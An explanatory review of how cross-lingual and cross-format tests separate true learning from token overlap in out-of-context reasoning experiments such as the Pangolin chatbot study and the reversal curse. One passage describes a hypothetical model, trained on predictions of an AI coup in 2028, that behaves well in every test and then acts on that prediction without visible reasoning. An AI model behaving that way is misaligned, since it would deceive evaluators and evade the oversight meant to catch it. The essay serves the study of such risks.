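# Cross-lingual and cross-format transfer tests as a control for token overlap

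## What is token overlap, and why test a model in another language or format?

A language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing to predict text. In a cross-lingual or cross-format transfer test, a researcher trains the model on a statement in one language or kind of text, then tests it in another. The researcher wants to find out whether the model learned the meaning of the statement or only a connection between words that happen to recur in the test.

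A small experiment by Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, shows why the question comes up. They invented seven chatbots, each with a peculiar habit. One, Pangolin, always replies in German. They further trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and some 300 paraphrases of it. None of these texts contained an example of Pangolin speaking German. Then they gave the model a question in English, such as one about the weather, and asked for Pangolin's reply. With enough paraphrases in the training set, the model sometimes replied in German.

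The model may have understood the sentence and acted on it, but there is a much simpler explanation. Training put "Pangolin" and "German" side by side hundreds of times, so the name may now raise the probability of the word "German" and of whatever usually appears with it. For a model trained on a lot of bilingual web text, that includes German sentences. This would not require the model to have any notion of what a chatbot is or what it means to answer someone.

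Meinke and Evans (2023) faced the same difficulty in *Tell, don't show*. They trained models on statements claiming, for example, that nearly all teachers in Italy are female, and then had the models write profiles of Italian teachers. They concede that "trivial pattern matching" might produce more women in the profiles, because the word "female" sometimes appears near the country's name in the training text.

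### Tokens and what training does to them

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens. Each token is a word or a piece of a word, and has its own number in a fixed list called the model's vocabulary.

The most common way to build that list is byte-pair encoding. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, demonstrate it on the text "set new new renew reset renew". The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit. The first pair merged is "n" and "e", which occurs four times, so "ne" becomes a unit. The next round merges "ne" and "w" into "new", and a few rounds later the vocabulary also includes "renew" and "set". Real tokenisers run tens of thousands of these rounds and end up with 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

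Text is split by frequency alone, regardless of meaning. Most English words are a single token, usually including the space in front, and rare words are split into pieces. In the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" is one token in the middle of a sentence but two tokens, "Any" and "how", at the beginning. Numbers tend to be split into chunks of three digits. Languages that make up less of the training text are also split more finely. For example, one Spanish recipe sentence of 16 words takes 33 tokens, while its 14-word English translation takes 18.

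The model receives only the list of token numbers. For each number it keeps a vector, a long row of values that training adjusts, and all further computation starts from these vectors. The numbering is arbitrary, so "dog" and the German "Hund" are unrelated entries until training gives their vectors something in common.

The model uses the vectors to compute how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. In an example from Stanford course slides (2025), the text begins "So long and thanks for all", and the model gives every word from "aardvark" onwards a probability and picks "the". The model answers questions the same way. To find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" is a positive sentence, one gives the model a text that ends in "The sentiment of the sentence ... is:" and checks which word it rates most probable.

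Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings inside it, so that the token that really comes next in a text becomes a little more probable given the tokens before it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. Fine-tuning on the Pangolin sentence therefore pushes up, among other things, the quantity

p(German | The Pangolin chatbot answers in)

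where the bar means "given that the text so far is". The procedure sets no other requirement, and many different changes to the weights would meet this one. Some would amount to knowing something about Pangolin. Another would be a surface association: a learned link between particular tokens that works without any representation of what they mean.

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, make the point with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model can get better at predicting it by storing only that "Paris" tends to occur together with "France" and "capital". Such a habit goes wrong when the words that keep company are not the right ones. They cite earlier work in which models named Toronto as the capital of Canada, because Toronto turns up near Canada so often. They also propose a neat way to catch the habit, which is to compare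 two probabilities:

p(Paris | The capital city of France is) / p(Paris | The capital city of France is not)

If a model has learned the fact, it should give Paris a much lower probability after "is not" than after "is", so the ratio should be large. If it has learned only that the words occur together, the ratio should stay near 1, because "France" and "capital" appear in both prompts.

### Statements, demonstrations and out-of-context reasoning

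The Pangolin sentence is a declarative statement, a training text that states something as fact. A demonstration shows the behaviour itself, such as a question to Pangolin followed by a reply in German. Meinke and Evans combined the two in one training set. Their demonstrations were chats in which an assistant turns down medical questions, such as one about an infected ear, with a reply that begins "Sorry". In the statements, they wrote that the model should answer questions about certain other body parts. A model can follow demonstrations by imitating them, but statements only describe the conduct, so a model that behaves accordingly has done more than imitate, unless a surface association explains its behaviour.

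In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses facts that it learned in training and that do not appear in the prompt, without writing out the steps. If the prompt had contained the instruction to answer in German, the reasoning would have been in context. Berglund and colleagues define out-of-context reasoning as a case where a training document influences the model's output even though seeing how the document relates to the prompt takes a sophisticated understanding of both.

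They also built a harder version of the Pangolin test to address this. The prompt asks how the AI made by Latent, an invented company, would reply, without mentioning Pangolin. The information that Latent makes Pangolin is in a separate set of training texts, so the prompt shares no keyword with the sentence about German. This is an improvement, but it does not quite rule out token overlap as an explanation. The prompt still shares "Latent" with one training text, and that text shares "Pangolin" with the other, so these two shared words could in principle link the prompt to German.

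Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, treat the transfer of knowledge between languages as a distinct form of out-of-context reasoning. This makes sense because if a model learned a fact from English text and is asked about it in Arabic, the prompt contains neither the fact nor the words in which the model learned it.

### How much survives translation

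Token overlap, in a test of this kind, is the set of tokens that the training text has in common with the test prompt or its expected answer. How much of it a translation removes depends a good deal on the language. Take a slightly longer version of the Pangolin sentence:

- English: Since 2023 the Pangolin chatbot has answered in perfect German.
- German: Seit 2023 antwortet der Chatbot Pangolin in perfektem Deutsch.
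- Arabic: منذ عام 2023 يجيب روبوت الدردشة بانغولين بلغة ألمانية مثالية.

| English | German | Arabic | Which English tokens survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2023 | 2023 | The digits, in both translations |
| Pangolin | Pangolin | بانغولين | The name, in German only |
| in | in | بـ | The whole word, in German only |
| chatbot | Chatbot | روبوت الدردشة | Possibly a piece such as "bot", in German only |
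| perfect | perfektem | مثالية | Possibly a piece such as "perf", in German only |
| answered | antwortet | يجيب | No whole word |
| German | Deutsch | ألمانية | None |
| . | . | . | The full stop, in both translations |

The exact token boundaries vary between tokenisers. Even the digits can differ in Arabic, since many Arabic texts write the year as ٢٠٢٣, with different characters and so different tokens. The rows for "Pangolin" and "German" matter most, because the suspected link is between those two words. The German translation replaces the word "German" but keeps "Pangolin", so a model that has merely tied something to the token or tokens for "Pangolin" would meet them again in a German prompt. The Arabic sentence spells the name by sound, so a human reader can still recognise it, but none of its Latin letters remain.

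Languages that use the same script (a writing system, such as Latin, Arabic or Cyrillic) share tokens for several reasons. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) lists cognates, which are related words such as "actor" in English and Spanish, and names such as "Batman". It also lists coincidences, where a shared token has different meanings, such as "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish.

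Words with the same meaning, or even the same sound, don't always share tokens either. *One Form to Transfer Them All* (Zhang, Jencks and colleagues, 2026) gives the Russian and Polish for "our porridge is tasty". The first two words, "Наша каша" in Russian and "Nasza kasza" in Polish, sound almost the same, but a tokeniser treats all their letters as different. The English "university" and the Spanish "universidad", however, share the piece "universi".

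Token overlap between whole languages is hard to measure. Kallini and colleagues counted a token as shared if it occurred anywhere in both halves of a large bilingual collection. By that count, 99% of the running German text consisted of tokens that also occurred in the English half, and for Arabic the figure was 61%. This method can make overlap look high even between languages with different alphabets, because a single stray occurrence makes a token count as shared, and web text has many of these, such as English words in Arabic sentences. Zhang, Jencks and colleagues corrected their measure for rare tokens, punctuation, mixed-language text and unequal amounts of data. English and Spanish still overlapped, but the three pairs in different scripts (Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam) had overlap at or near zero.

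These figures measure shared spelling and are a poor guide to how closely two languages are related. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2025) points out that a measure based on identical tokens places Hindi and Urdu far apart, although they are close relatives. Such pairs are useful for a transfer test because the written words change completely while much of the grammar stays the same.

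Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, take this idea to its limit by creating a second copy of English. They keep the text and the way it is split into tokens the same, but add the vocabulary size to every token number. If the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, token 812 becomes token 50,812. Both copies would look the same to a human reader, but the model receives no token in common between them. The copies therefore have disjoint token spaces, as two languages do when they use entirely different tokens.

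### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

The control is to train the model on a statement, then change the language or format of the test while keeping its meaning, and see whether the effect remains. The baseline is a model that never saw the statement, since some answers are likely anyway. If neither "Pangolin" nor "German" occurs in the prompt, nothing triggers a link between their tokens, but knowledge about Pangolin should still apply.

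Researchers can reduce the token overlap between training and test by different amounts. Meinke and Evans stayed within English and replaced "female" with "woman" or "women" in some of their training statements, so that the word they measured in the output never appeared beside the country's name. Changing the format alters more of the text. For example, a model may be trained on an article and tested with a question, a chat or a task. The names usually stay the same, but the phrases around them change. Researchers can also train a model on tasks and test it with questions. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which researchers fine-tuned models on risky choices and then asked them to describe themselves. Changing the language replaces nearly all the ordinary words, and changing the script replaces most of the names as well.

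Researchers can apply the same control without training anything new. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) is an early example. Influence functions estimate how much each training text contributed to a given output. The researchers took an English query about shutting down an AI and another about water, and found the ten most influential training passages for each. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English passages again. These languages suited the test because Turkish uses the Latin script and Korean does not.

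A question in German would not show whether a model has learned Pangolin's habit of answering in German, because almost any model answers German with German. A question in Arabic would. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), which borrows the character, describes the habit as "Responds in German regardless of the language of the query", so a model that had learned that statement should answer an Arabic question in German too.

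This matters to people who want to shape a model's values by training it on statements. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of English documents saying that the assistant is honest with the people it works for. If the model learns only a link between the words "assistant" and "honest", that link may hold in English conversations about honesty. But it would fail when the words change, such as when a user writes in Korean, or when the model is filling in a company's accounts and nobody has used either word.

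The same question arises for statements that nobody wants a model to act on. Meinke and Evans imagine a model that is trained on predictions that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028 and behaves well in every test before then. They worry that when the year comes, it might draw the conclusion for itself without writing out any reasoning that people could check. It would be less worrying if the model had learned only a link between words, because the prediction could then affect only prompts that repeat its wording.

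## What could a strong or a weak result show?

Suppose a developer trains a model on English documents about honesty, tests it in Korean, and finds almost no effect. The model could have learned at least three different things from those documents, and two of them would lead to this result. The result alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned only a link between English words.

### Three hypotheses and two tests

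Applied to the sentence about Pangolin answering in German, the three hypotheses are:

- Surface association: the model has only a link between the tokens for "Pangolin" and "German".
- Language-bound meaning: the model represents Pangolin as something that answers in German and can use this however an English speaker phrases the question, but not when the text is in Arabic or Korean.
- Language-independent concept: the model uses the same representation whatever the language of the text, so the fact is available in all of them.

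Linguists draw a similar distinction between bilingual people, and *Don't Trust ChatGPT when Your Question is not in English* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies it to ChatGPT. A compound bilingual has one meaning for both the English "knife" and the French "couteau". A coordinate bilingual has a separate meaning for each word, much like the language-bound meanings above. A subordinate bilingual has one set of meanings, tied to the stronger language, and translates into and out of it. None of these types corresponds to surface association, because bilingual people are assumed to know what such words mean.

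It is less obvious what would count as having a concept for a language model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Researchers found a pattern of activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that appears when a text refers to the bridge, in several languages and under various descriptions, and when the model receives a picture of it. The pattern reaches full strength only for this bridge. These findings leave open the possibility that the pattern merely accompanies mentions of the bridge without affecting what the model does. But when researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. On this account, a representation must affect what the model does to count as a concept.

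Beckmann and Queloz also separate concepts from the facts that connect them. A model may have a language-independent concept of the German language and still store Pangolin's habit as a link between English tokens. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) reports concept representations that do not depend on language, but this doesn't settle much here, especially as the experiments covered only very simple concepts. A transfer test examines only how the model stored one new statement.

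Two tests can tell the hypotheses apart: a same-language test, which stays in English but removes the shared words, and a cross-lingual test.

| What the model stored | Same-language test | Cross-lingual test |
|---|---|---|
| Surface association | Fails | Fails |
| Language-bound meaning | Passes | Fails |
| Language-independent concept | Passes | Should pass |

The last entry says "should" because the model must also understand the target language and cope with whatever else the test demands.

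Results usually fall somewhere between a clear pass and a clear fail. In Meinke and Evans's experiment about teachers on Llama-2 7B, a model from Meta, the statements multiplied the odds of the stated gender by about 4.3 when the prompt named the country, but only by about 1.4 when it named just the capital city. Part of the original effect may have been surface association, but some of the drop could also come from the extra step of connecting the capital with its country. A mixture would not be surprising either, since Beckmann and Queloz describe simple heuristics that keep working in a model alongside more sophisticated mechanisms.

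### The argument from weak transfer

To get from a weak cross-lingual result to a conclusion about what the model stored, one needs four premises:

1. If a model stores a fact as a language-independent concept, it can give the fact in any language that it handles.
2. The model handles the target language.
3. The test measures whether the model has the fact, and not some further skill.
4. Transfer to the target language is weak.

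If all four are true, the model did not store the fact as a language-independent concept. But it may not have stored a surface association either, because a meaning tied to one language would produce the same result.

Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same 50 factual questions in six languages. It answered 96% correctly in English but only 68% in Chinese. They take gaps like this as evidence that ChatGPT is not a compound bilingual, because a compound bilingual should do about equally well in both languages.

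Premise 1 is a common assumption. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, write that a shared representation is reflected in consistent answers across languages. A single model would refute the premise if it held a fact in a shared form and used it in one language, but could not produce it in another language that it handles well. This could happen because, as *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) points out, a model may represent a concept without using it when it generates text. Two studies also offer indirect evidence against the premise. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, found that making a model's representations of two languages more alike left transfer essentially unchanged, and Gaber and colleagues found almost no transfer of facts even between two copies of English.

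Whether premise 1 holds also depends on how "concept" is defined. If a representation counts as language-independent only when the model can reach it from every language it handles, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A model might represent a fact in detail and reason with it in English, yet not meet this definition because it cannot reach that representation from Arabic. With a looser definition, the conclusion would be more interesting, but the premise might well be false.

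Premise 2 is doubtful if the model also does badly on target-language questions that require no stored facts. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) controls for this with a reading comprehension test, where the passage contains the answer. Its statistical analysis includes each model's score on this test in each language, so that a poor grasp of the language is not mistaken for missing knowledge.

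The ChatGPT experiment had no such control, and its other results cast doubt on premise 2. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 68% in English to 52% in Chinese, even though Zhang and colleagues class these questions among the tasks that depend least on language. They checked the Chinese versions of their maths questions and found no translation errors, but ChatGPT may still have had a weaker command of Chinese.

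To refute premise 3, a researcher can keep the fact and the language the same and change only how the model has to show what it knows. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give an example from grammar. A researcher can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence, or skip the question and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better on the probability comparison, so a model that answers the question wrongly may still be sensitive to grammar. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that cannot reply in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability.

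Millière and Rathkopf call the mistake of ignoring such obstacles "auxiliary oversight", and they list two other obstacles. A model may fail a question only because it has to answer at once, and succeed when it can write out its reasoning. A competing process may also interfere. In models trained on a simple kind of arithmetic, memorised answers got in the way of a general method that the models had already formed.

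Cross-lingual tests may also require the model to recognise a name in a different script. Bandarkar and colleagues found that supplying the original name helped most when the question was in a different script. The model may also have to combine two pieces of knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained a model on the birth years of invented people and on translations of their names, then asked for the birth years in the other language. Its accuracy averaged 9.6% across nine languages, compared with 5% for guessing.

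The weak cross-lingual scores might reflect trouble with combining two facts rather than a failure to carry knowledge between languages. In a comparable test entirely in English, the model learned one person's birth year and that someone else was born in the same year. Asked when that other person was born, it scored 5%, no better than a guess. The cross-lingual score in this case was slightly higher.

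In premise 4, "weak" is meaningful only in comparison with something else. If a model barely learned a fact in English, a low score in Arabic provides little evidence about transfer. Gaber and colleagues correct for this with a cross-lingual equivalence score (CL_eq), which gives the value of seeing a fact once in another language as a percentage of the value of seeing it once in the test language.

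Chance isn't always the right baseline. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026), each question had five possible answers, so guessing should yield 20%, but a model with no training on Persian got 26% of the Persian questions right.

### How a strong result can mislead

If a model does well in the target language, the obvious conclusion is that it learned more than a link between tokens. This holds only if:

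- the test shares no names, digits or cognates with the training text;
- the model's training text in the target language did not contain the fact;
- the model could not guess the answer from looser associations;
- the model did not translate the question in written reasoning.

Names and digits are easily overlooked sources of token overlap. In the birth-year test by Hu and colleagues, a character called XenoGlimmer becomes XenoSchimmer in German, so half of the name stays the same, and the answer "2010" has the same digits in both languages. The model scored 18% in German and 4% in Arabic. Leftover overlap may explain some of that difference, but French and Italian also use the Latin alphabet and reached only 8.5%, so a shared alphabet doesn't explain the German score by itself. A stricter test would replace the names completely and use ordinary words as answers. When von Rad and colleagues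 measured shared knowledge, they took a similar precaution by leaving out answers, such as "Paris", that two languages spell identically.

It is harder to rule out that the model learned the fact in the target language. Ifergan and colleagues note that a model can give the same correct answer in two languages from two separate copies of the fact. To test for this, they change the answer in one language and check whether it also changes in the other.

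Oji and colleagues tried to remove the second copy instead. They took a model trained on English and trained it further on Persian web text, at first deleting only sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact they wanted to test, such as Einstein and physics. The model still picked the right Persian answer for 30.1% of the facts it got wrong in English. It is unlikely to have carried these over from English, so the Persian text probably still contained clues, perhaps spread over neighbouring sentences. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of a fact, such as Einstein, the figure fell to 24.4%, about the same as without any Persian training. Invented facts avoid this problem because no other text contains them.

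The same experiments show how much a model can gain by guessing. Someone with a Persian name was probably born in an Iranian city, so if only one of the five options is Iranian, the model can answer from the name alone. After the stricter deletion, the model got 42.4% of the Persian questions right with randomly drawn wrong options, and 32.4% with wrong options that resembled the right one.

Written reasoning can undo the control. Bandarkar and colleagues studied five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that they almost always reason in English, whatever the language of the question. A model that translates an Arabic question into English brings back the tokens the researcher removed. It could then find the answer through a surface association between English words and translate it into Arabic. A researcher can prevent this by making the model answer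 immediately.

A model might also do something like translation internally, without writing it out. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* describes two views among researchers. One is that models represent concepts in a universal form, and the other is that the representations centre on the language that dominates the training text, usually English. This matters less for a transfer test, because if the model uses the same representation for every language, it is arguably a language-independent concept even if it leans towards English.

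### How much each result should change one's mind

Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who passes an exam by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves. They argue that language model researchers watch for the first case and tend to forget the second. This omission is serious for cross-lingual tests, because a model with the right concept can fail in many ways, even after a careful researcher has ruled out most of the ways a surface association might succeed.

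A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose that surface association and a language-independent concept are the only options and equally likely at the start. A model with only a surface association gives a weak result 95% of the time. A model with a concept also gives a weak result 60% of the time, because it stumbles over an unfamiliar name, for instance. By Bayes' rule, the probability of surface association after a weak result is

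P(surface | weak) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

Among 100 models that have a concept and 100 that have only a surface association, 155 would give a weak result, and 95 of those would have only a surface association. A weak result therefore raises the probability of a surface association from 50% to only 61%. The other 45 would give a strong result, and 40 of those would have a concept, so a strong result raises the probability of a concept from 50% to 89%.

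The 60% is the figure that nobody knows, and the answer changes a great deal with it:

| Chance that a model with a concept gives a weak result | Probability of surface association after a weak result | Probability of a concept after a strong result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% |
| 60% | 61% | 89% |
| 90% | 51% | 67% |

A weak result is strong evidence against a concept if models that have the concept rarely fail the test, but almost no evidence if they fail nine times in ten. The arguments about premises 1 to 3 are about which row of this table is closest to the truth.

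A strong result is less informative if the test leaves names and digits unchanged, because a surface association might then produce one 30% of the time instead of 5%. If a concept again produces a weak result 60% of the time, a strong result would raise the probability of a concept to only 57%.

The calculation so far leaves out language-bound meaning. Suppose all three hypotheses are equally likely at first, and language-bound meaning gives a weak cross-lingual result 95% of the time, as surface association does. A weak result then lowers the probability of a language-independent concept from 33% to 24%, but it raises the probabilities of surface association and language-bound meaning only from 33% to 38% each. Separating those two requires a same-language test.

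## Does learning from statements survive a change of wording or format in the same language?

Models trained on a fact in only one wording often fail same-language tests that change the wording, the word order or the task. Models trained on many different texts about the fact tend to do much better. In several experiments, though, the model had stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the new prompt, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model learned only a link between words.

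### Acting on a description

The seven chatbots that Berglund and colleagues invented in 2023 are a demanding test of this kind, because the model has to act on the descriptions as well as remember them. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Kakapo picks out the name in a text, Narwhal judges a text's sentiment, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". After training on the descriptions, the model answered 100 test questions as each chatbot, with the chatbot's name in the prompt.

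In the first version, the training set repeated one sentence per chatbot 300 times. The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading. With the 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%.

Berglund and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations from three other chatbots, to teach the model that chatbots behave as described. Without paraphrases, the score stayed at the baseline even with these demonstrations. Replacing a tenth of the repeated sentences with paraphrases, while keeping the training set the same size, was enough to raise the score above the baseline, so the improvement came from more varied wording rather than more text.

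The model had learned the sentences despite its low score of 17%. When the researchers asked in a new wording what a chatbot does, even the smallest models learned to answer almost perfectly. Training on statements therefore carried over well to questions but poorly to actions.

Token overlap also affects the seven tasks differently, which the average doesn't show. Quokka's description contains the whole expected reply, so a model could succeed by reciting its training text. At the other extreme, Albatross's description contains no part of any particular wrong answer, and a link between "Albatross" and "incorrectly" would not produce one.

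In the two-document version, where the prompt names the company, Latent, but not its chatbot, Meta's LLaMA-13B scored highest, at 9%. With one prompt, though, GPT-3 models replied in German to most of the test questions. Berglund and colleagues think only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, although the indirect link through "Latent" and "Pangolin" is another possible explanation.

A description can affect a model's later behavior even if the model rarely acts on it at first. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the descriptions and then trained it to write film reviews by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely. A review earned up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for being in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. After 500 steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A control model whose training left out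 only the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to write in German. The result may not require much understanding, because reinforcement learning could have amplified a surface association that made German replies even slightly more likely.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* later used the same kind of material to test the reverse task on GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-3. After training on descriptions of chatbots, GPT-4o could infer a chatbot's name from examples of its replies.

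### Taking away the shared words

Meinke and Evans addressed token overlap more directly. Their training set included 300 profiles of individual teachers that conflicted with the statements. For example, 80% of the European teachers in the profiles were men, while the statements gave the reverse for Italy, a country missing from the profiles. The statements covered six such countries, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia. The researchers also ran the experiment with the directions swapped.

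The test prompt was "Teacher from Italy:", and the profile that followed normally began with "Male" or "Female". To measure how far the statements had moved the model, Meinke and Evans defined a direction-adjusted effect (DAE):

DAE = s × ( log [ p_M(Female | x) / p_M(Male | x) ] − log [ p_D(Female | x) / p_D(Male | x) ] )

Here x is the prompt with the country's name, M is the model trained on profiles and statements, and D is a model trained on the profiles alone. The sign s is +1 if the statements say the teachers are women and −1 if they say the teachers are men. The DAE is how much the statements change the log-odds of the two genders, with a positive value for a change in the stated direction. An effect of 0 means the statements made no difference, and 0.69 means they doubled the odds of the stated gender.

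The researchers then removed shared words in four ways. The table gives the effect for each and, in brackets, the factor by which it multiplied the odds.

| Version of the experiment | GPT-3 175B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 (×1.7) | 1.46 (×4.3) |
| Prompt names the capital city instead of the country | 0.31 (×1.4) | 0.35 (×1.4) |
| Statements name only large cities, prompt names the country | 0.22 (×1.2) | 0.45 (×1.6) |
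| Statements use "men" and "women", never "male" or "female" | 0.35 (×1.4) | 1.06 (×2.9) |
| Profile gives the teacher's name before the gender | Not run | 0.87 (×2.4) |

Because the name comes first, the model has to choose between, say, Giulia and Marco before any word for a gender appears. Meinke and Evans had Llama write 1,000 profiles for each country and counted the genders. Generating that many with GPT-3 would have cost too much.

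The effect stayed positive in every version, so a learned link between "Italy" and "Female" can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the effect should vanish when either word is missing. The statements also guarded against word matching from the start by using phrases like "not male" about as often as "female". Training on "not male" would make a model that only matched words more likely to write "Male".

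The effect did shrink, however, and word matching may explain part of the loss. GPT-3 kept 42% to 67% of its original effect. Llama kept 73% when the statements avoided "male" and "female", but only 24% when the prompt named the capital. Some of this loss would occur even in a model that understood every statement perfectly. For example, if most teachers in Milan are women, it is reasonable to expect the same of Italy, but the first fact doesn't imply the second.

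The design also has a gap, because each version removes only one of the two linked words. "Rome" often appears near "Italy" in a model's earlier training data, and "women" near "female", so a chain of associations could still connect the statement to the answer. Changing both the country and the gender word would be a stricter test, and translation into another script does roughly that.

Even the original effect is modest. If GPT-3 would otherwise have made 20% of a country's teachers women, an effect of 0.52 raises this to about 30%. Increasing model size helped less than one might expect, since the smallest GPT-3 model, with 0.4 billion parameters, already had an effect of 0.31. In the experiment on medical questions, the statements changed the log-odds of "Sure" over "Sorry" by 0.58 ± 0.36. Meinke and Evans considered this too weak to have much practical consequence.

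### The same words in the opposite order

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a test can be almost impossible for a model even when it repeats every word of the training text, so token overlap is not enough to produce a right answer. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each fact that all kept the name and description in the same order.

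When the training texts gave the description first, the model correctly answered 96.7% of questions like "Who is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*?" When the texts gave the name first, it answered 0% correctly, and the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. Models trained with the description first scored 0.1% when given the name and asked for the description.

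The model got the high score on test questions that the researchers had kept out of the training set, so it could transfer what it learned from statements to questions. It failed only when it had to produce the first half of a sentence from the second half.

A likely explanation is that models are trained to predict text from left to right. Training on a sentence that starts with "Uriah Hawthorne" makes the title more likely after the name, but does not directly make the name more likely after the title. A surface association between tokens therefore has a direction.

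Berglund and colleagues tried using larger models, adding other facts that appeared in both orders, rewriting the statements as questions and answers, and increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples. None of these remedies worked. They also found what looks like the same weakness in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on.

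Researchers disagree about what the reversal curse shows. Berglund and colleagues describe it as a basic failure of logical deduction in training, but add that a model might have drawn the reverse conclusion and still not produce it when prompted. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to left-to-right prediction. In its controlled experiments, models that saw facts in both orders answered test questions almost equally well in both directions, and the researchers conclude that the models had understood inverse relations all along.

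Results from tests with the fact in the prompt support this second reading. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same celebrity data in two ways. Fine-tuning on the data led to almost no correct reversals, and the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce as answers, whatever the question was. With the entire dataset in the prompt instead, the model got nearly all the reversals right, which shows that it could reverse a statement in its prompt.

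Lampinen and colleagues also built a harder test from a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for everything. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote 2,200 short articles about this world and tested rephrased facts, reversals and simple deductions, such as that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. The wrong options were equally familiar from training. For example, "gruds are zept" might be a wrong option because "telk are zept" was a true statement about another animal.

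Here fine-tuning did produce more correct reversals than guessing would. The researchers suggest that related facts can help. If the training text includes "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", for example, the model may get from eagles to birds through an association with wings rather than by deduction. Having the facts in the prompt still worked better overall, even for some rephrased statements. The gap narrowed or disappeared when the researchers added model-written rephrasings, reversals and further inferences to the fine-tuning data.

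Changing the mix of training data can also reduce the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this method to get a model with a billion parameters to answer 50% of reversed questions. Another approach hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to restore them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models trained this way succeed only if they have practised predicting the item that the reversed question asks for. The models' internal representations looked like two separate entries, one for each direction, with little sign of a single fact that could be used in both. So even a model that passes a reversal test may have learned two separate associations.

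Translation often changes word order, so the answer may come before the name in one language and after it in the other. The reversal curse could then cause a low score on a cross-lingual test, even if the change of language had no effect.

### One wording or many

It is hard to know what a large commercial model has read. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half.

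Trained on one biography per person, the model could reproduce the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger models and more than a thousand repetitions of each text did not solve the problem. Trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, the model answered 96.6% correctly.

Changing the sentence order helped more than changing the words. Five rewordings with the sentences in a fixed order brought the score to 41%, while five random orders of the same six sentences brought it to 70%. The birth date, the one fact that always came straight after the name, was an exception, with 33% correct after a single biography.

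To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal state, and applied it at different points in each biography. In the model with one biography per person, the probe could identify Anya's employer at the word just before "Meta Platforms", but one sentence earlier it was right only about 2% of the time. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, rather than to Anya herself, so a question that mentions only her name is unlikely to retrieve it. In the model with five varied biographies, the probe could predict nearly all the facts right after the name.

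This is probably the clearest example of a surface association, and it also shows how varied text can replace such an association with something more useful. When the same fact appears in many contexts, the person's name may be the only thing that reliably predicts it.

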